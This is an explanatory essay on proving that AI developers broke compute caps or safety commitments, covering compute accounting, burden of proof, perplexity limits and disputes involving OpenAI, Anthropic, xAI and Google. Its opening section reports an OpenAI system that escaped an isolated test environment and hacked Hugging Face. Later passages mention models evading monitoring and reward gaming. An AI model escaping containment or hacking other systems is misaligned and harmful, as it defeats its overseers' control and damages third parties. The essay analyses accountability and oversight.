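# Proving that an AI developer broke a compute limit or a safety commitment

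## Commitments, breaches and what it means to prove one

AI developers have made many promises about how they will develop advanced models. Some concern computing power, such as how much a company will use on a single model or what it will report about its use. Others concern safety, such as a promise to run a certain test before every release. A *commitment* is any promise of either kind, whether the developer made it voluntarily, agreed to it in a contract or is bound to it by law. A *breach* is conduct that contradicts the commitment's wording at the time. The date matters because developers revise their rules. If a company skipped a test in March and adopted a rule requiring it in May, it did not break that rule.

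Proving a breach requires evidence of the wording in force on the day in question and evidence of what the company did. The wording is usually public, so most of the difficulty is in proving the conduct, which mostly took place on the company's own machines and in front of its own staff.

### The promises of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He argued that a more capable group of AI agents could have turned the Hugging Face attack into a catastrophe, and that AI is playing a growing part in building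 its own successors.

Amodei's plan has three parts. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic took on the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called them the key step in making promises about pace verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

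Sam Altman of OpenAI replied on 12 September that he agreed. He called independent evaluators with such access "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026) reproduced both posts.

These replies promise less than they seem to. As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out, neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's three words contain no commitment. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman did commit OpenAI to evaluators. He also said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", in a post quoted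 in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Nobody outside OpenAI, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how fast it would otherwise have gone, so it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that the company had broken this promise.

More definite promises followed on 29 September, when leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company must have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. In December the companies accepted dates, including 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for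 the auditors to finish their work.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent audits would remain "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their measures. Both criticisms would be much weaker if outsiders could tell when a company had broken a commitment.

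### Where a commitment comes from

What follows from a breach depends on the source of the commitment, and so does what the accuser has to prove.

The September accord is a voluntary pledge, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Accusers usually rely on publicity. A public promise can still become legally enforceable indirectly, because consumer-protection law forbids companies to mislead their customers. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could punish a signatory that broke the accord. It also complained that the accord does not define the sanctions or who decides whether a company's controls are "robust".

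California is already trying a similar route against OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the state's Attorney General argues that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances of strict control and constant oversight over its experimental tests. An accuser who takes this route has to show that a statement was misleading, which differs from showing that a company broke a promise, because a company can make a promise honestly and then fail to keep it.

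Some pledges are unpublished, so outsiders have no text to check a developer's conduct against. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

A safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which risks it tests for and which safeguards each level of risk requires. The developer can change these rules. Without a law to enforce it, a framework is about as binding as a pledge, but under California's SB 53, large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they fail to follow their own frameworks (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

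An agreement between companies is a contract. Normally only the parties can sue to enforce it, for money or a court order to perform it, and outsiders may never see the text. Competition law also restricts deals in which rivals jointly limit what they produce, so an agreement to slow down together may be illegal, and courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver.

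A statute binds a developer whether or not the developer agrees, and lets a public authority punish violations. Its coverage can depend on how much computing a developer uses. The California law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, while the safety requirements of the EU's AI Act generally start at 10^25 operations for models deployed in the EU. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

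A treaty would bind governments and would apply to developers only through the national laws that implemented it. Other governments would respond to a breach with protest, sanctions or withdrawal from the treaty. No treaty yet limits how developers train AI. Amodei sketched a range of possible treaties, from a ban on AI help with biological weapons to a full pause. The Indian Express reported that such a pause was unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

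### Compute, in operations and in chip time

*Compute* is the computing work that AI chips do. Its basic unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, such as 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A company may instead record its compute in *GPU-hours*. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

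An accurate log of GPU-hours can leave a dispute about FLOP unsettled, because converting chip time into operations also requires knowing how fast the chips actually ran. Suppose 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. One GPU-hour is then 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and the run reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 69 million GPU-hours, or 29 days. At half that speed, the run would total only 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 29 days and stay under California's threshold.

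*Training* builds or changes a model. *Inference* runs a finished one, for example to answer a customer's question. A *compute cap* is an agreed limit on the compute used for one training run, or on the share of a company's compute that goes to a stated purpose. To check the second kind of cap, an auditor has to know what the chips were doing as well as how many were running.

Compute is attractive for verification because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that large training runs need big clusters of chips that are comparatively easy to monitor, that the work is measurable, and that only a few companies have the equipment. The Board considered it possible, now or soon, to verify the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and inference, but judged current techniques inadequate for verifying a model's inner workings to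 another party. A promise about the size of a training run is therefore much easier to check than a promise that a model has no hidden aims.

### Burden, standard and the two errors

Even good measurements leave some doubt, and legal systems have rules for which side that doubt counts against. The *burden of proof* is the duty to establish a disputed fact, and the side with that duty loses if it fails to do so. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. In American and English civil cases, the accuser usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than false, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

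The burden of proof matters most when one side holds nearly all the evidence. A developer that reveals nothing may win if the accuser carries the burden, but loses if the burden is its own. Under EU law, according to Kodama and Chen, a developer of the largest models that declines to sign the EU's code of practice carries the burden itself and must show that it complies by other adequate means.

Whoever decides whether a developer committed a breach can make two kinds of error. They can find a breach where there was none (a *false accusation*) or clear a developer that committed one (a *missed breach*). Given the same evidence, a stricter standard of proof makes false accusations less likely and missed breaches more likely.

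Even a fairly accurate test can also produce mostly false accusations when breaches are rare. If 10 of 200 training runs exceeded a cap, a test that flags 90% of the runs over the cap and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 9 real breaches and 19 compliant runs, so about two out of three accusations will be false. Applying a second test of the same quality to those 28 runs would leave about 8 real breaches and 2 false ones, while missing about one more real breach. This works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's, which isn't the case for two estimates that both start from the developer's own figures.

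### Showing that something did not happen

A record of a single oversized training run is enough to prove that a developer exceeded a cap. Proving that it never did so requires accounting for every chip it could have used, including rented ones, over the whole period, and any gap leaves room for doubt. This is why people who design checks distinguish the *prover*, who must show compliance, from the *verifier*, who examines the prover's evidence.

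OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pacing its work, at times by pausing internal training and at times by holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone can check whether customers have access to GPT-6.1 Astra. A pause in internal training is harder to verify, because training happens inside private data centres and an outsider who sees no sign of it has learned very little.

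Sometimes the accuser has the harder task. If a company promised to hire an auditor by 31 December, an outsider alleging a breach has to show that it didn't, and cannot search every contract the company has signed. If the company did hire one, it can quickly settle the matter by producing the contract. It therefore makes sense in such cases to ask the developer for proof, and to draw some inference if it refuses.

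### Who can try, and what they can see

A regulator can demand documents, but it has to know what to ask for and get an answer. California's suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The attorney general says the true extent of the violations is unknown because of the company's lack of transparency. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and engaged constructively with the state.

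A contract determines what an auditor can see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's outside assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation. But a researcher said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the staff's internal messages.

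Employees often know the most, but each knows about only a small part of the company, and they risk their jobs by speaking. Journalists depend on them. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks, which reporters could not have learned from OpenAI's publications.

A rival sees the finished product and has the expertise to judge what it took to build. It may also hire the developer's former staff, though their confidentiality duties limit what they can pass on. A rival gains even from a false accusation, so someone else needs to check its evidence. A campaign group usually has only public documents. It can compare them closely, publish any contradictions and ask a regulator to act.

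### The order of work

A case normally starts with the evidence that is easiest to obtain and ends with the most intrusive. For example, if a developer is alleged to have trained a model above a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a campaign group could take the first three steps alone, but would then need an insider or someone with a right of access.

1. The accuser words the allegation: which commitment, in which version, which model, over what dates, and which operations count towards the cap.
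2. The accuser collects what the developer has published and looks for statements that already conflict with the commitment.
3. Specialists estimate the size of the run from outside, using what they can learn about the chips, the electricity and the model.
4. An auditor or regulator examines the developer's compute records, and turns to measurements from the hardware if there is reason to distrust them.
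5. Evaluators inside the company, employees and court orders fill the gaps, for instance on whether managers knew the size of the run.
6. The accuser puts the case to the developer and hears its answer, as the European Commission must before it can impose a fine under the AI Act.
7. A court, a regulator or the public weighs what remains against the standard of proof and decides whether the developer exceeded the cap.

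## Turning a commitment into a claim that evidence can settle

The complaint that a company "broke its promise on compute" is too vague to confirm or refute with any log. An accuser has to split the promise into elements and find evidence for each one. If one element can't be proved, the allegation fails, however strong the evidence for the others is.

Suppose a developer promised in January to "keep training below 10^26 FLOP this year". The accuser has six things to settle:

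- who is bound, for instance whether the promise covers a subsidiary or partner that did the training
- which act it limits: a single training run, or all the year's runs added together
- which quantity, meaning which operations count towards the total
- which period, since a run might begin in December and end in February
- which exceptions apply, perhaps for safety research
- which version of the text was in force, if the developer changed it in June

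The complaint then becomes something like "between 1 January and 31 December, the developer or a company it controls used more than 10^26 operations to train one model, and no exception in the January text applied." Each part of that claim corresponds to a record, such as a company register, a training log or a dated copy of the promise.

When the wording of a commitment allows two readings, as it often does, it makes sense to test the conduct against the one that favours the developer. If the conduct breaches the commitment even on that reading, the ambiguity doesn't matter. If the conduct complies on that reading, the dispute is about what the wording means, and more logs won't help. This was largely the case in the dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

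### Which operations count

The quantity is the hardest part of a compute commitment to define, because making a model takes much more than one training run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting all the compute a developer uses to make a model, whether or not the results end up in the released version. They worry that under a narrower rule developers would shift work into exempt categories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches.

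Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, with specific exclusions. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

Casper and colleagues would count a training run that goes wrong after three weeks, because trying several versions and keeping the best is part of how developers get a good model. The Joint Research Centre definition, on its face, leaves the run out because it changed nothing in the deployed model. But if the developer restarted from a copy saved at the end of the second week, the first two weeks did contribute to the deployed model and only the third was wasted.

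Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, counts under both definitions. But it is hard to know when to stop adding to a model's total. A developer that updates its model every month might be adding to one total all year or starting a new model each time, and Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates blur the distinction.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The chips may spend most of their time generating the attempts, which is inference, rather than changing the parameters. A cap that covers "training" but not "inference" could miss most of this work. Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, raises the same problem. If one synthetic dataset is used to train three models, the rule also has to state whether all the compute used to generate it counts toward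 each model, or only a third.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the direct development cost of its V3 model at less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that V3 was trained on the outputs of a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, a technique called distillation, and that the figure left out the cost of training R1. A figure like this can be accurate for the costs it counts and still greatly understate what it took to make the model.

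They would also count compute that a developer buys from others. A company that rents chips can log the hours itself, but one that pays to query another company's closed model sees only the bill. In that case they would accept a reasonable estimate of the operations, and they suggest a separate limit on cost because the bill is exact. They would exempt models and datasets that anyone can download free, unless the same developer had released them shortly before the project began (they suggest six months). Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

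To see how much the rule matters, suppose a developer has promised to train a model with no more than 10^26 FLOP, and everyone accepts its logs. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the cap is 10.

| Work | Compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 0.6 | 6.8 |
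| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Abandoned pretraining run | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Training the teacher model | 2.0 | 13.0 |

The developer is 40% under the cap if only the final pretraining run counts, and 30% over it if all the compute counts. California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Under that rule the total is 8.6, which is below the cap. The total can also depend on where the training took place. If the reinforcement learning and the teacher's training ran on rented chips, and the cap covered only the developer's own data centres, the full count would fall from 13.0 to 8.6.

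Different counting rules can produce different totals from the same accurate logs, so certifying the logs does not settle whether the developer broke its promise. When a promise gives no counting rule, the accuser is safest using the narrowest plausible one. For example, a final pretraining run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed the cap no matter what else is counted.

Casper and colleagues would exempt from compute caps any work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the caps don't discourage it. This gives a developer slightly over its cap a reason to relabel other work as safety work. To counter this, they propose an itemised report in which the developer justifies every exemption and estimate, so that an auditor can challenge any of them. They accept that some grey areas will remain, such as basic research that later helps to build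 a model.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this effort 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date". This excluded anything it acquired later, so the pledge was much smaller than the fifth of all OpenAI's compute that people often remember. Suppose OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by then and would have them for four years. The pledge would come to 10,000 chips, or about 350 million GPU-hours. If the company later had 500,000 chips, the pledged 10,000 would be only 2% of the total. The word "secured" is also unclear, since it might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

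The timing is even looser, since OpenAI could deliver the 350 million GPU-hours evenly, at about 88 million a year, or deliver very little until the fourth year. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled for compute.

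This is good evidence that OpenAI was not delivering the compute evenly, but it doesn't quite prove a breach. A refused request shows that the team wanted more chips without showing how many it had. On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, the four years run until July 2027, and the company could argue that safety work by other teams counts towards "this effort". An accuser could reasonably answer that OpenAI abandoned the effort when it dissolved the team, but that is an argument about what the promise meant.

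Outsiders lack the two records that would settle most of this: a list of the compute OpenAI had secured on the day of the announcement, and a ledger of GPU-hours by team and month since then. A *verified compute allocation disclosure*, a regular, independently audited report of how a company used its compute, would supply the ledger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for developers to report, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. Such reports would help with a pledge like OpenAI's only if they had a separate line for the work the pledge covers.

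### Anthropic's promise to define its next safety level

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In it, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully kept a promise it made in 2023. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the safety levels worked. The company later added that its current framework contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise required Anthropic to define both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" before training an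 ASL-3 model.

The outcome depends on whether the promise governed release or training. If it governed release, the revised text applied in May 2025 and Anthropic did not breach the old one. If it governed training, the accuser needs to know when training began. The old text could still apply if a training log gives a start date before the October 2024 revision took effect.

The accuser would also have to show that Anthropic had "reached" ASL-3. The company said it had adopted the safeguards as a precaution, without determining that the model required them. The 2023 wording did not provide for a model that might or might not be at the next level.

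Critics can reasonably complain that Anthropic dropped a promise when it became inconvenient. Obsolete found that the main version history did not flag the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. But proving that the revision was itself a breach takes different evidence. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. Minutes showing that the board never approved a change would prove a breach of those rules.

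### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the start had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

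The announcement gives the length of the delay and mentions two months, but it doesn't give the original start date. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, a six-week delay would end on 13 December. If it had planned to start on 30 November, the delay would end on 11 January, and a start on 2 January would be too early even though it fell in the promised month. An accuser would therefore need an internal plan from before the delay that gives the original date, and a log showing when the run began. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as the start, because developers usually do smaller test runs first.

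*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. It also noted, in the company's favour, that Anthropic's filing for its share listing, dated 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so the disclosure makes it more likely that Anthropic really did move something. The filing also shows that the company had decided on a delay before it could get any public credit for the essay, but it doesn't establish the dates.

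Amodei announced a second restriction as an experiment. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in capabilities research, meaning work intended to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

Here the accuser has to establish when the 14-day period began. Suppose pretraining ends on 1 March and reinforcement learning ends on 20 April. If the period runs from the end of pretraining, it is over by 15 March, before the model is finished, and the restriction has achieved little. The accuser also has to show that the model "advances the frontier", which is hard if Anthropic never said it did.

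A record of a breach would consist of an access log showing that a job used the model on, say, the fifth day, and a document showing what the job was for. One such job would be enough, unless it was exempt under the distinction between capabilities and other research. Tech Trenches objected that the essay promises no such log and names nobody to check the 14 days, though Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge which research is exempt. These details will matter more if Congress takes up Amodei's proposal to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, because an undefined starting date would be a much more serious defect in a law than in a voluntary experiment.

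### Limiting perplexity instead

Even a precisely worded compute cap may fail to limit a model's capabilities. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some at the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A developer could therefore keep a promise to stay under 10^26 FLOP and still release one of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

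In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that developers adopt shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

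A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a test text of N tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Lower is better. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, which means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

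On OpenAI's own test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

A verifier with access to a model can check a limit on its loss by running it on a test text, without reconstructing months of chip use or deciding whether an abandoned run counts. But the parties have to agree on the test, because different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and datasets produce different scores, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Only the first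 model would break a rule against going below 0.90, even though the two are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. As for the dataset, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought that a third party could fairly easily make a shared one.

Larsen and colleagues were more worried about cheating. A developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. It would then pass any perplexity limit. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer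 has hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating, for instance if the developer switched to a training method that doesn't aim to predict the next token.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

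| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that developers would game the measure. He added that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise its score. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) summarised the reply and noted that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

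Pachocki had already conceded much of this. He listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of perplexity and proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan's preferred mix includes benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors based at the company. Larsen and colleagues supported a perplexity limit as one part of a wider set of rules, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance, but OpenAI's proposal does not name such a party.

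Perplexity is also harder than compute to check from outside, because a training run gives no outward sign of the loss it reached. Customers normally get a model only after reinforcement learning, so a verifier would need the developer to hand over the pretrained version. A dishonest developer could hand over a compliant model and hide a better one. To catch that, the verifier would have to account for the developer's chips, just as under a compute cap.

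## What a developer's published documents can prove

Once an accuser has worded the allegation, they can turn to what the developer has published. The main documents are the safety framework and the *system card*, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Blog posts and executives' remarks can add to them.

A developer's published documents are much better evidence against it than for it, because the developer chose every word. It has an obvious interest in being believed when it writes that its monitoring is excellent, but not when it writes that its monitoring is inadequate. Courts also generally let an accuser use a party's own statements against it.

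### When a developer contradicts itself

Public documents make the strongest case against a developer when it has published both a rule and a report of conduct that the rule forbids. The accuser then doesn't have to measure anything, because the developer either broke its rule or published a false account of its own model.

xAI came close to this in August 2025, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' safety policies. xAI's new framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a MASK score of 71.9%.

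That establishes the company, the model, the number, the date and the version of the rule, so only the exceptions remain in dispute. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher answered that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models do. That is a good reason for a rule to cover coding models, but it doesn't show that xAI's rule covered them. The accuser has to check the August text to show that. If the text covers every model, with no exception for coding, xAI invented the exception afterwards.

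xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. This is weaker evidence of compliance than 71.9% is of a breach. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone gives a score near 50% a margin of about three points either way, and a developer that runs its own test also controls the settings.

### When a document leaves something out

The absence of a safeguard from a system card is usually poor evidence that the developer lacked it, because developers leave out a great deal. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows the company to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes its account of cybersecurity safeguards as a public summary of a longer internal report.

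A developer's failure to mention a safeguard is stronger evidence that the safeguard is missing if developers usually mention the ones they have. Suppose an outsider is initially 80% confident that a safeguard exists, and that no developer claims a safeguard it lacks. If developers mention half of their safeguards, an omission raises the probability that this one is missing from 20% to only 33%. If a law made them mention 95%, the same omission would raise it to 83%.

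A duty to disclose also lets the accuser make a second, easier allegation that the developer failed to report. If the law requires a developer to report how it followed its framework, and the report doesn't mention a safeguard the framework requires, the developer either skipped the safeguard or left out something it had to report. The developer might still answer that the law required only a summary, or that it lawfully redacted the detail.

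When a developer has no duty to publish its evaluations, the absence of a publication does not show that it skipped testing, as Google's February 2026 update to its Deep Think reasoning mode illustrates. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added on follow-up that Google had done additional ones.

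A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Deployment records confirming this would show that Google's first answer was wrong, and would be far better evidence than the missing publication.

Even a compulsory disclosure can be false, and outsiders may have no way to tell. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied laws that make developers describe their training data, and found a gap between what these laws require and any means of ensuring that the disclosures are accurate. Questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. It is also much harder to show that a list of datasets is complete than to show that the developer used the ones on it, because the tester has to guess what is missing.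 Shen and colleagues suggest that the pressure to check disclosures may have to come from people who know the truth, such as data workers and vendors.

### How much outsiders can check

Three studies have scored developers' public claims. A low score in any of them is not a finding that a company broke a commitment, though it is easy to mistake for one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against eight commitments from 2023. The rubric gives credit for behaviour that a company has publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54%.

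A zero means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit under the rubric. A company that guards its weights well could still score zero if it kept its methods secret, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Describing protections that don't work could also earn a company a good score. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies making public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

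In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tested whether outsiders could validate a claim using only the information released with it. The audit covered 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and scored each claim on six fields related to reproducibility. Only about 13 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders lacked access to what they needed to repeat it. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few for a precise estimate.

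In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated how well the documentation supported 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Stanford runs HELM, so the figures cover more than developers' own documents.

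None of these researchers compared what a company did with what it had promised, and a claim that can't be checked may still be true. The scores do indicate how often an accuser who has only public documents will be unable to check a claim, which is about four times in five on Chaudhury's figures. They also matter where the developer has the burden of proof, because a claim that nobody can check shouldn't help it meet that burden.

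### What SB 53 requires

California has attached legal duties to some of these documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It is aimed at catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its stricter rules cover developers above the 10^26 FLOP threshold that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

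- publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and secures its model weights, and then follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, any role for outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months
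- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It also protects employees who report violations.

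Kodama and Chen list four grounds for a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, based on its severity, so the total depends partly on how a court counts violations. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a campaign group cannot bring the case. Gallagher doubts that the penalty deters a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion.

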